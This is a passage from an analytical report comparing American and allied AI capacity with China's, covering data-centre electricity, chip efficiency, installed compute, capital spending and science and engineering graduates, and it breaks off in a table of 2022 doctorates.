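This growth burdens the American grid much more than the Chinese one. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that total American demand will rise by nearly 2% a year, and that data centres will account for about half of the increase. That share is consistent with the forecast growth of 240 TWh over six years, which averages 40 TWh a year, since 2% of the roughly 4,000 TWh that the country uses is about 80 TWh. In the European Union, demand will grow by 2.3% a year to 2030, according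 to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*.

The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) reports that China's electricity demand is growing by 5.5% in 2026, mainly because of factories and electric cars. China uses roughly 10,000 TWh a year, so that growth is about 550 TWh, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Data centres would add about 29 TWh a year to that, which Chinese utilities could easily absorb within their normal expansion.

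The IEA's *Energy supply for AI* projects that worldwide electricity generation for data centres will rise from 460 TWh in 2024 to just over 1,000 TWh in 2030 and 1,300 TWh in 2035. Growth would slow from about 14% a year before 2030 to about 5% a year afterwards. This slowdown is one of the less certain parts of the forecast. The IEA has since written that growth after 2030 could be faster, because companies are investing to relieve the shortages of chips and power equipment that now limit it.

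### How much AI capacity is in the pipeline

The IEA's totals cover all data centres, including those for video streaming and ordinary cloud storage. Xie and colleagues tried to count only AI data centres. They gathered public evidence on 9,946 data centres and looked for signs of AI use, such as reported AI hardware, dense racks and liquid cooling. In November 2026 they estimated that AI data centres had 13.8 GW of capacity in 2024 and will have 48.5 GW in 2030 if developers follow their published plans. US capacity would grow from 9.2 GW in 2024 to 35.3 GW in 2030, or 73% of that year's world total, while China would have 2.5 GW in 2030.

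These figures are probably too low, especially for China. Assuming roughly 2 kilowatts per AI chip, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the 4.5 million chips that Nvidia made in 2025 and the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026 would need about 21 GW. That is already 60% of the growth that Xie and colleagues expect over six years, without counting chips from Google, Amazon or AMD. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 would need 3 GW, more than the estimate allows for all of China in 2030.

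Much of the shortfall comes from how Xie and colleagues count. They can include only what companies and governments disclose, and they leave a site out of the AI total if the evidence is too weak. American developers announce large projects to attract investors and must apply for public permits, while Chinese operators may disclose less. The 48.5 GW is therefore best read as a minimum, and the 14-to-1 ratio between the United States and China isn't a reliable measure of the real gap.

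Satellite images also suggest faster growth. The IEA used them to track construction at 93 large AI sites and found that capacity had grown tenfold in two years, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). Fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 GW, about as much as Xie and colleagues expect from 391 sites. Some of those projects will be late or smaller than planned. The four largest campuses in the inventory account for 10.1 GW, more than a fifth of the 2030 total, so a delay at one would noticeably change that total.

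### Could China power 280 gigawatts of data centres?

Goujon and colleagues estimate that China will have enough electricity in 2030 for 280 GW of data centres. That is more than double their projection for the United States, and more than their projection for the rest of the allied bloc combined. The United States and the other members together could still exceed 280 GW.

Most of the power would come from China's existing coal plants. China has recently added roughly 100 GW of coal capacity a year, and most of its plants run well under 50% of the time. A 1 GW plant that raised its running time from 50% to 80% would supply another 0.3 GW on average. At that rate, 280 GW of constant supply would require about 930 GW of coal capacity, and China has more than 1,000 GW. Wind, solar and hydroelectric plants could replace some of the coal when the weather allows.

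The estimate is therefore plausible as a yearly average, but less certain for the hours of highest demand, such as hot summer evenings. Data centres run day and night, so they need power in those hours, when households and factories may need many of the same coal plants. China could cover part of any shortfall with batteries or more power plants, and it has several years to add them.

The 280 GW is also a ceiling on what China could supply, and China is unlikely to use close to that much by 2030. It is two and a half times the constant load that the IEA expects from all the world's data centres that year. The IEA expects China's data centres to add a load of only 20 GW between 2024 and 2030.

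### Correcting for less efficient chips

A gigawatt produces less compute in a Chinese data centre than in an American one. Goujon and colleagues compare Huawei's CloudMatrix, built from Ascend 910C chips, with Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system. The Huawei system uses 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing power. If that ratio holds until 2030, then in terms of American hardware China's power is worth

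280 GW ÷ 2.5 = 112 GW

Goujon and colleagues round this to 110 GW and conclude that China would still have enough electricity to match the total compute of the United States in 2030. The margin is thin. 280 GW is more than double American capacity if that capacity is below 140 GW, but after the correction China can match the United States only if American capacity is 112 GW or less.

The assumption that the ratio will stay at 2.5 is weak, because both systems in the comparison are already on the market and both companies will have replaced them by 2030. Nvidia claims 5.4 times more performance per megawatt for its next generation. If the baseline for that claim is the GB200 and Huawei makes no progress, the ratio rises to 13.5. If Huawei instead improves its efficiency 2.7-fold, the ratio rises to 5.

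| Energy per unit of compute, Huawei relative to Nvidia | Assumption | Value of China's 280 GW in Nvidia terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Present ratio holds to 2030 | 112 GW |
| 3.3 | Present ratio, adjusted for Huawei's weaker software | 84 GW |
| 5 | Huawei improves half as fast as Nvidia | 56 GW |
| 13.5 | Nvidia improves as claimed, Huawei not at all | 21 GW |

The second row adjusts for DeepSeek's finding that, relative to an H100, a 910C delivers only about three quarters of its rated speed. If Nvidia's newer systems get as close to their rated speed as the H100 does, Huawei's systems need a third more energy than their specifications suggest to do the same useful work.

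A ratio of 5 or more is realistic for the chips that each company will sell in 2030. Much of the improvement in efficiency usually comes from new process nodes, and SMIC's next node is only a small step. Huawei can increase a chip's speed by adding silicon, but the extra silicon also draws power. Huawei's first stacked AI chips will not arrive until 2030.

The ratio for chips in use will change more slowly than the ratio for new chips, because in 2030 American data centres will still be running many Blackwell chips and Chinese ones some Nvidia chips. The ratio also depends on the task, because Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Their energy disadvantage is therefore smaller when they are used to generate long answers for users than when they are used to train models.

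At a ratio of 5, China could run about half as much compute as the United States in 2030 if both used all the power that Goujon and colleagues think they could have, which is 110 GW for the United States. China's compute would then be equivalent to 56 GW of American capacity, which is still more than the 35.3 GW in the published plans for American AI data centres and many times what Huawei could fill with chips. Electricity would not limit China before 2030 at any of the first three ratios, and probably not at the fourth.

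### Why allied data centres wait for power

Outside China, a developer can often get chips sooner than a grid connection. In the United States, the developer applies to the local utility or grid operator, whose engineers study whether existing lines, substations and power plants can handle the extra load. If they can't, the developer has to wait for upgrades. The IEA finds that data centres often reserve a larger connection than they need at first and fill it gradually, so some reserved capacity stays unused while other projects wait. 金融界 reports that in some of the main growth markets, planned projects would use more power than the current peak load.

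New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to Xie and colleagues. A line that enters planning at the end of 2026 would open between 2030 and 2034. Permits account for part of that time, and opposition from residents is growing over electricity prices and pollution.

Equipment is scarce too. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers have long backlogs. Data centres also need transformers, which convert the grid's voltage to the level the building uses, and power electronics, which control the current inside it. The IEA expects AI servers to use four times as much power in the same space in 2027 as in 2025, which will put more strain on suppliers of both. Some of this equipment depends on materials from China.

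Many American developers plan to avoid the queue by generating power on site, mostly with gas. Xie and colleagues expect on-site plants to supply 20% of the electricity for American AI data centres in 2030, or about 35 TWh. This share roughly indicates how far developers expect the grid to fall short. In Texas, on-site plants account for more than half of the planned growth in AI capacity and reach 5.3 GW by 2030.

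The IEA's forecast is higher, at 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. It covers all data centres, while Xie and colleagues count only AI sites with documented plants for everyday use. Both forecasts depend on planned projects, and satellite images show that only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects in the United States have started clearing land or building.

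On-site power is also hard to provide. An AI data centre's load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, as thousands of chips start or finish a calculation together. A gas plant can't follow such swings by itself, so the site also needs batteries to smooth the load. It needs spare turbines too, in case one fails. The IEA calculates that a site has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses.

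Whether on-site generation saves time depends mostly on turbine deliveries. Xie and colleagues write that crews can install gas turbines within weeks, while the IEA doubts that on-site generation is a faster route for data centres at scale. Both can be right, because turbines are quick to install but new orders may take years to arrive. Developers who reserved turbines early will gain the most, while the rest may end up waiting for turbines instead of a grid connection.

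### What could ease the shortage in the 2030s

The quickest remedies make better use of the existing grid. A grid built to meet the highest demand of the year has spare capacity at most other times. A utility can connect a data centre sooner if the operator agrees to draw less power during the few hours when the grid is at capacity, either by postponing work or by switching to batteries. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, and many sites will need batteries anyway to handle swings in load.

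New supply will take longer. Goujon and colleagues think the situation could change substantially in the 2030s if today's investments bring advanced nuclear reactors, geothermal plants, long-duration storage and better transmission technology to commercial scale. Japan and South Korea are preparing to make more grid equipment and generators, which would shorten the wait for American buyers. Manufacturers can expand turbine and transformer factories with known technology, so shorter waits for that equipment are more likely than rapid growth in advanced nuclear power, which is not yet commercially proven.

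More efficient chips would increase compute even without new power plants. If Nvidia's claim holds, an operator who replaces GB200 systems with the next generation could get about five times as much compute from the same power connection. A power shortage would then slow the growth of allied compute but not stop it. The shortage would also make efficient chips more valuable, because an operator with a fixed power supply earns more with each extra unit of compute it can run.

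Goujon and colleagues expect Chinese AI hardware, such as Huawei's, to have trouble competing in countries where electricity is scarce unless it becomes more efficient. China may respond by selling chips together with solar panels, batteries and other energy equipment. But a large data centre also needs a steady supply from gas, nuclear or similar sources, which these packages would not easily provide.

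### Can cheap power make up for weak chips?

The case for China's advantage is that total compute matters most, and a company can get it from a few efficient chips or many inefficient ones. The inefficient chips use more electricity, but that hardly matters if electricity is cheap and plentiful. Huawei's CloudMatrix and SuperPoD systems take the many-chip approach.

A cost comparison shows how far this can work. Epoch AI puts the price of an Ascend 950DT at $20,000 and that of a B300 at $40,000. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, and runs constantly for five years, with electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour in China and 10 cents in the United States.

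| | Chips needed | Cost of chips | Cost of electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One B300 | 1 | $40,000 | $9,000 | $49,000 |
| Ascend 950DTs with the same memory bandwidth | 2 | $40,000 | $9,000 | $49,000 |
| Ascend 950DTs with the same 4-bit arithmetic speed | 6.75 | $135,000 | $30,000 | $165,000 |

Cheap electricity matters for work that depends on memory bandwidth. At American electricity prices, the two Ascends would cost about 18% more than the B300 over five years, and at half those prices they would cost the same. For work that depends on arithmetic, such as most training, cheap electricity makes little difference because the chips themselves are the main expense. Even with free power, the Ascends would cost nearly three times as much as the B300 and its electricity.

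This comparison assumes that a Chinese company can buy as many Ascend chips as it wants, which it can't. 280 GW would power 140 million chips at 2 kilowatts each. Huawei will make about 1.5 million in 2026, and at that rate it would take more than 90 years to make enough chips to use all that power. At 6 million chips a year, Goujon and colleagues' most optimistic estimate for 2027, it would take 23 years. They also conclude that China's challenge is to make enough advanced chips and improve their efficiency.

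A power shortage on the allied side would help China only by leaving allied chips idle, and a very large share would have to be idle to close the gap. If Nvidia's customers could find power for only half of their new chips in 2026, Huawei's output would equal about 8% of what those customers could run, instead of just under 4%. A shortage that severe would probably lead Nvidia to make fewer chips, and it would be very costly for American companies, but most of the gap would remain.

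Electricity could matter more in the 2030s if China solves its chip problem. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Those chips would need 48 to 72 GW if they were no faster than the Ascend 950 and drew 2 kilowatts each. Four years of production at the top of that range would use up the whole 280 GW. But China would also keep building power plants. If it continued to add 100 GW of coal capacity a year and ran the new plants 80% of the time, they alone would supply 80 GW more each year.

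## Investment and installed compute

Spare electricity and new factories don't add to a country's compute until someone buys and installs chips. Corporate accounts show how much companies spend on this, and China's government publishes figures for the country's AI computing capacity.

### How deliveries build up into a stock

A country's stock of compute at the end of a year equals the previous year's stock, plus the chips it installed that year, minus the chips it retired. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of spending by American technology companies, reports that Google assumes in its accounts that servers last six years. In the invented example below, every chip runs for six years. Installations are 1 unit in year 1, double each year until year 8, and then stay at 128 units a year.

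| Year | Installed | Retired | Stock | Share of stock installed that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64 | 1 | 126 | 51% |
| 8 | 128 | 2 | 252 | 51% |
| 9 | 128 | 4 | 376 | 34% |
| 10 | 128 | 8 | 496 | 26% |
| 13 | 128 | 64 | 768 | 17% |

In year 8, chips installed in the last two years make up three quarters of the stock, so a rival that started late could come close to the same stock by matching only those two years of installations. After installations level off, the stock keeps growing for another five years.

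The six-year chip lifetime is an accounting assumption. Chips can run longer, and an operator short of power may replace them sooner with more efficient ones.

### What China reports

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology measures AI computing capacity in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.

| End of | Exaflops | Added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
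| June 2025 | 788 | – |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 802 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 |

China's intelligent computing capacity was 788 exaflops at the end of June 2025 (环球网, *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS*, 2025) and 1,882 exaflops in March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). The newspaper 人民日报 reports the latest total and its 177% growth in a year. The ministry's five-year plan for information and communications, 信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划 (2026), gives the figure for December 2025 and sets a target of 9,800 exaflops for 2030.

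Growth has slowed since the end of 2025. Capacity doubled in the second half of that year but rose by only 37% in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about 89%. Chinese firms may have installed unusually many chips in late 2025, or the ministry may have started counting more sites. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that another agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, put the total above 2,450 exaflops at the end of July. That would mean almost as much new capacity in one month as in the previous quarter, so the two agencies probably count differently.

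The target is modest by comparison, requiring growth of 44% a year from the end of 2025. At the pace of early 2026, China would reach it in late 2028. Even if annual additions stayed at about 1,200 exaflops, the total would reach roughly 7,500 by the end of 2030.

### Converting the target into H100s

An exaflop of 16-bit arithmetic needs twice as many H100s as an exaflop of 8-bit arithmetic, so the conversion depends on which precision the ministry uses. 人民日报 and 新华社 (2026) both label the June 2026 total as 16-bit. The plan doesn't state a precision for the target, but its figure for 2025 fits the same series, so the target is almost certainly 16-bit too. The H100 performs 989 trillion such operations a second:

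9,800 exaflops ÷ 989 trillion operations a second = 9.9 million H100e

Most recent AI chips, like the H100, do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so this is close to what Epoch AI's 8-bit measure would give for the same machines. The table shows the results for other ways of counting.

| If the ministry counts | H100 speed, trillion operations a second | June 2026 | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|---|
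| 16-bit | 989 | 2.2 million H100e | 9.9 million H100e |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 1.1 million | 5 million |
| Ordinary 32-bit | 67 | 33 million | 146 million |

The 32-bit reading is impossible in practice, because it would mean China already has more compute than Nvidia makes in a year. Chipmakers often advertise twice the speed for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the numbers. If the ministry adds up those advertised speeds, the 16-bit results also fall by half.

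Precision also determines whether China's 2025 target for AI compute was far too low or nearly right. An earlier Chinese plan, translated by CSET as *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), called for more than 300 exaflops of total computing power by 2025, with 35% of it, or 105 exaflops, for AI. China reported 15 times as much AI compute for the end of 2025, but the plan did not state a precision. If it counted in 32-bit, H100s that met the target would provide about 1,550 exaflops in 16-bit, almost exactly what China reported.

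China's target for its total stock of compute in 2030 is 9.9 million H100e. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100e, so Nvidia would produce the equivalent of China's 2030 target in about five months. In 2028, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100e, doing so would take about five weeks.

The official figures are at least consistent with what is known about chip supply. China added about 600,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. Huawei's expected output for the year is 880,000, or 440,000 in six months, and other Chinese designers and imports could have supplied the rest. To reach the target, China needs about 1.7 million a year from mid-2026. Even if it retired all the compute it had in June 2025, it would need only a tenth more new chips.

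Installed capacity also exceeds capacity in use. 人民日报 reports that operators had filled 71.4% of the racks in China's computing centres of all kinds. 人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告 (2025), a study by the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, finds that use of AI computing centres varies widely, especially among those that local governments and state-owned platforms built.

### The ratio between the two stocks

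Goujon and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China had 15%. If China's 788 exaflops in June 2025 were 15% of the world total, the United States had five times as much, or about 4 million H100e.

The American stock has since grown faster. McGuire's figures imply that Nvidia made around 13 million H100e in 2025. If those chips went into service between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and three quarters of them went to the United States, the American stock reached about 14 million H100e, compared with China's 2.2 million, and the ratio rose to more than six to one. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI and the ministry may count different machines, and because it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design. The rise in the ratio is more certain than its exact size. Nvidia's output in 2026 is 26 times Huawei's, and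 the ratio between the stocks keeps rising as long as the ratio between new installations is higher.

### The $532 billion is not a budget for AI

OODA Loop's *China targets fourfold boost in AI computing capacity by 2030* puts the investment in the ministry's plan at 3.8 trillion yuan, which it converts to $532 billion. eHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) converts the same sum to $566 billion.

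The investment in the ministry's plan is for all information infrastructure, including mobile networks and fibre. It covers five years of spending by telecom operators and large internet companies, and the total is less than 3% higher than the 3.7 trillion yuan of the previous five years.

The plan also looks low next to what companies already spend. It averages 760 billion yuan a year, while Goldman Sachs estimates that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu will spend about $102 billion (roughly 700 billion yuan) on AI in 2026, according to 东方财富网. That would leave almost nothing for the telecom operators. Either the ministry leaves out much of the internet companies' spending, such as data centres abroad, or the AI boom has pushed spending above its forecast.

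### American and Chinese spending

Goujon and colleagues find that American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. The ratio has probably fallen since. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*) and about seven times Goldman's figure for the four Chinese companies.

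The totals aren't perfectly comparable. The American one includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. In the third quarter of 2026, only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in spending went to its cloud business. But the American total also leaves out Oracle and other large builders of data centres.

Quarterly accounts allow a cleaner comparison because they cover the same companies in both years. 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增* (2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba together spent 131.9 billion yuan from July to September 2026.

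| July to September | Four US companies | Tencent and Alibaba | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $114 billion | $6 billion | 18 to 1 |
| 2026 | $210 billion | $19 billion | 11 to 1 |

American spending rose by 84% and the two Chinese companies' spending nearly tripled, but the gap between them grew from about $108 billion to $191 billion.

One quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Most of the Chinese increase came from Tencent, whose spending was 6.3 times that of an unusually low quarter a year earlier. Tencent has also been paying in advance for compute, without which its free cash flow, the money left after investment, would have been 86 billion yuan higher. Alibaba's spending rose by 60% over the year but was a quarter lower than in the previous three months, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Alibaba attributes part of the annual increase to higher component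 prices, so its compute grew less than its spending.

A dollar also buys less compute in China. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. If both sides spent the same share of their budgets on chips, and the Chinese companies bought only Huawei's, outspending them seven to one would buy about 24 times as much new compute. That is close to the actual ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026.

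Forecasts beyond 2027 are scarce. Fitzgerald thinks the four American companies are likely to spend about $1 trillion in 2027. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), a brief that an AI system wrote from market data, puts the commitments of those four and Oracle at more than $3 trillion over the coming years. Google's accounts support part of that total, listing $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. But these contracts cover energy and inventory as well as data centres, and they run for different lengths of time, so they don't convert easily into yearly spending.

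Morgan Stanley forecast in the spring that Chinese cloud companies, telecom operators and government bodies would spend $130 billion in 2030. That already looks too low. If the four companies in Goldman's estimate increased their spending by 37% in 2027, the rate that Fitzgerald's figures imply for the four American companies, they would spend $140 billion that year.

### Allied projects outside the United States

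The American total already includes many data centres in Europe and Asia, because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build there too. Adding every announced foreign project would count some twice.

Goujon and colleagues note that the European Union, Japan and South Korea are preparing plans for large data centres. The European plans far exceed their funding. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to raise €20 billion for four or five "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. By June, 76 groups had expressed interest, with proposals for at least 3 million chips in total. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the Commission's sites would hold 1 to 1.25 million H100e, while the groups' proposals would add up to 7.5 million. Even the Commission's sites would need private investors to supply much of the money, so neither figure represents financed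 capacity.

South Korea is further along than Europe. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. At the same conversion rate, that is about 650,000 H100e, or more than a quarter of China's installed total in June 2026. Most of the buyers are large companies that can pay for the chips themselves, so these plans are more likely to go ahead than Europe's proposals.

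In 2024, Japan's government promised more than 10 trillion yen in support for chips and AI by 2030. Much of that is for factories such as Rapidus's, so the total is a poor indicator of how much compute Japan will install.

All these projects are small compared with the American buildout. Xie and colleagues list published plans for 35 gigawatts of AI data centres in the United States in 2030 and less than 11 gigawatts outside the United States and China, some of it outside the allied bloc. The allies contribute far more to the lead by making chips than by installing them.

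### What keeps each side growing

On the allied side, a few companies decide how much to build, and they need to believe that customers will pay for it. Over the year to September 2026, the four American companies had $62 billion of free cash flow, down 70% from a year earlier. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow. Raising the four companies' spending from about $730 billion to $1 trillion would take another $270 billion, which would have to come from higher revenue, borrowing or new shares.

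The companies expect the revenue to come. Amazon thinks its cloud business can grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. Meta acknowledges its Muse AI takes a lot of compute to run, but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If such forecasts are wrong, investors may stop funding further growth well before the companies run out of electricity or chips.

Chinese companies also have limited funds. Tencent and Alibaba had a combined free cash outflow of 104 billion yuan in the third quarter. But their more immediate problem is getting chips. In November 2026 the US government proposed rules against Chinese cloud companies renting advanced chips abroad (EconoTimes, *Alibaba Faces Proposed U.S. Chip Curbs as Cloud Growth Comes Into Focus*, 2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's next AI model would now take longer to train (Ganglani, *Alibaba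 and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, 2026).

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* that the company may reduce its goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, and that its capital spending may fall somewhat. He plans to put more money into domestic chip supply instead. He also said that "domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected", as quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). 饶 reports that Alibaba expects its heaviest investment in 2027 and early 2028, as its chip unit, T-Head, increases supply.

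The Chinese state can sustain demand when companies hesitate to invest. It can direct telecom operators to build, lend through state banks and let local governments pay for computing centres. This risks waste, because officials may build where few customers need the capacity.

### If AI investment fell

A downturn would slow allied purchases within a year or two, but it would leave the existing stock in place. The table shows how much that stock would limit the effect of a downturn. The assumed allied stock at the end of 2026 is 30 million H100e. Nvidia will have made about 38 million in the three years to that date, though some of those chips are in other countries or don't have power yet. The table excludes retirements, which would remove only a few million by 2030.

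The two projections for China's installed compute in 2030 are 9.9 million H100 equivalents, its official target, and 25 million, roughly what it would have if Huawei followed Epoch AI's optimistic scenario.

| Allied purchases, 2027 to 2030 | Allied stock in 2030 | Ratio if China has 9.9 million | Ratio if China has 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow to 100 million a year by 2028, then level off | 380 million | 38 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
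| Stay at 23 million a year | 122 million | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Fall by half | 76 million | 8 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Stop completely | 30 million | 3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

The ratio of allied to Chinese installed compute would be about 11 to 1 at the end of 2026. If allied purchases then stayed flat, the ratio would hold steady if China met its official target but fall by more than half in the optimistic scenario. China could come close to parity by 2030 only if the allies bought almost nothing for four years while Huawei did extremely well.

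Such a complete halt is very unlikely, partly because companies have signed large contracts. In a downturn, they would also keep their buildings and power connections. About 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes to data centres, which the company expects to last seven to 40 years. After a short downturn, it could fill them with new chips much faster than it could build new ones.

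The effect on chip factories would last longer. TSMC plans its capacity around expected AI sales. If it cancelled plants in 2027, the bloc would have fewer advanced wafers in the early 2030s even if demand had recovered by then.

A fall in demand would affect China later. Chinese companies want more AI chips than domestic factories can make, so demand could drop somewhat without reducing installations. Lower memory prices would hurt more, because the state would have to replace the revenue that CXMT is counting on to expand its HBM production.

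## Science and engineering graduates

A country can buy chips much faster than it can train people to design, make and use them. A Chinese child born in 2016 will turn 18 in 2034 and could finish a doctorate around 2044. Everyone who will earn a bachelor's degree in the 2030s is already at school or older, which makes graduates the easiest AI input to forecast. China awards far more science and engineering degrees than the United States, and its falling birth rate will hardly reduce the number before 2040. The allied bloc as a whole still awards more doctorates than China, but China is catching up.

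### From births to degrees

A forecast of graduates starts with births and multiplies them by a series of shares:

degrees = births × share who enrol × share in science and engineering × share who finish

Chinese students finish college at an average age of 23.7, according to Asia Times (2023), though a student who starts at 18 and takes no breaks can earn a bachelor's degree at 22. A doctorate comes at about 28. Migration has a negligible effect on China's population, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute (BOFIT, *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year*, 2026), so births are a good guide to the number of 18-year-olds.

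| Year of birth | Births | Reach 18 | Finish a bachelor's degree | Finish a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17.9 or 18.8 million | 2034 | 2038–2040 | about 2044 |
| 2019 | 14.7 million | 2037 | 2041–2043 | about 2047 |
| 2023 | 9.0 million | 2041 | 2045–2047 | about 2051 |
| 2024 | 9.5 million | 2042 | 2046–2048 | about 2052 |
| 2025 | 7.9 million | 2043 | 2047–2049 | about 2053 |

These are official figures. The 2019 figure is from BOFIT, the 2023 figure is from The Star's *Birth rate falls to lowest on record* (2026), and the last two are from Caixin's *China's Population Decline Accelerates as Births Hit Modern-Era Low in 2025* (2026).

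Sources differ on how many children were born in China in 2016, the peak year. NewsDay's *China's demographic alarms blare as births hit historic low* puts births in 2025 about 10 million below that peak, which implies 17.9 million for 2016, while AcademicJobs' *China University Enrollment Decline* gives 18.83 million. School enrolment supports the higher figure. Caixin's *China's Baby Bust Hits Primary Schools as Enrollment Plunges* (2026) reports that about 14.6 million children started primary school in 2025, 22% fewer than at the peak in 2023. The 2023 intake was therefore about 18.7 million, and most of those children were born in late 2016 or 2017. The lower figure probably predates the revision of birth statistics that followed China's 2020 census.

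### When the number of students falls

China's college-age population will peak at 91 million in 2034 and then fall by 31% to about 63 million in 2040, according to Caixin's *China's Shifting Demographics Set to Reshape College Admissions* (2026). The education minister, Huai Jinpeng, expects student numbers to peak slightly earlier, in 2029 at high schools and in 2032 at universities (Zou, *China's primary school population peaks, middle school to follow*, 2025).

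The drop continues after 2040. People aged 18 to 22 in 2045 will have been born between 2023 and 2027. If births in 2026 and 2027 match those of 2025, this age group will number about 42 million, less than half its size in 2034.

About 18.7 million children started primary school in China in 2023, 16.2 million in 2024 and 14.6 million in 2025. After 12 years of school and four of university, they would receive bachelor's degrees in 2039, 2040 and 2041. If the same share of each year group graduates, the number of bachelor's degrees will start to fall around 2040, and the number of doctorates in the mid-2040s.

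The college-age population starts to shrink at different times in different provinces. In Hebei, near Beijing, it will peak in 2032 and fall 30% over the following five years, while in some north-eastern provinces it is already shrinking, according to Global Neighbours' *China's Shifting Demographics Set to Reshape College Admissions*. Hu, Gong and Duan (2026), in *Prediction of Higher Education-Age Population Changes at the Provincial Level in China*, write that provinces also differ in how many universities they have, which complicates the response to these changes. Some universities may close or merge while others are still short of places.

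### How far higher enrolment can delay the fall

China can offset part of the decline by sending a larger share of young people to university. The usual measure is the gross enrolment rate, which is the number of students of any age divided by the college-age population. It rose from 60.8% in 2024 to 61.3% in 2025, according to the education ministry's bulletins, *2024 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2025) and *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026). AcademicJobs reports that the government's target for 2035 is 65%.

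In 2025 China had 48.7 million students in higher education, including those in part-time and online courses. The table shows how many it would have at an enrolment rate of 65%, and the rate that would keep the number at its 2025 level.

| Year | College-age population | Students at 65% enrolment | Rate needed for 48.7 million students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 91 million | 59 million | 53% |
| 2040 | 63 million | 41 million | 77% |
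| 2045 | 42 million | 28 million | 115% |

Higher enrolment could therefore delay a fall below today's level until about 2040, but not much longer. In 2023 China had 11.6 million new college graduates and only 9 million births. Even if every child born that year finished college, there would be fewer graduates than in 2023.

AcademicJobs also cites a forecast of 70 million students by 2035. This looks too high, since it would require an enrolment rate of about 77%, well above the government's target.

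The number of doctoral students depends much less on births, because so few people take doctorates. The 201,600 students who began doctorates in 2025 are about 1% of a year group of 18 million. China would need to enrol about 2.5% of the 7.9 million children born in 2025 to fill the same number of places, which would be a big but possible increase.

Government policy matters more. An October 2024 directive from China's central leadership, *关于加快推动博士研究生教育高质量发展的意见*, calls for more doctoral places, more funding and new programmes in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine. The number of new doctoral students rose 18% the following year.

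### How many degrees each side awards

China's lead over the United States is largest at the bachelor's level. In 2016 China awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering, compared with almost 800,000 in the United States, according to Inside Higher Ed. Chinese universities awarded 5.2 million ordinary bachelor's degrees in all subjects in 2025.

They also awarded 1.05 million master's degrees that year. In 2022, about 261,500 of the 780,000 master's degrees were in engineering, according to Statista's *Number of graduates from master's and doctor's degree programs at public universities*. If engineering kept its share, about 350,000 of the 2025 degrees were in engineering.

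In the United States too, growth has been fastest at the master's level, especially in computing. US universities awarded 91,000 master's degrees in computer and information sciences in 2024, up from 25,000 ten years earlier, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). Bachelor's degrees in the field more than doubled to 122,000. Across science and engineering, master's degrees grew by 77% over the decade, while doctorates grew by only 13%.

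Doctorates are the easiest degree level to compare across the bloc. The table shows the number of science and engineering doctorates awarded in 2022, from the National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026).

| Country | Doctorates in 2022 |
|---|---|
| China | 53,400 |
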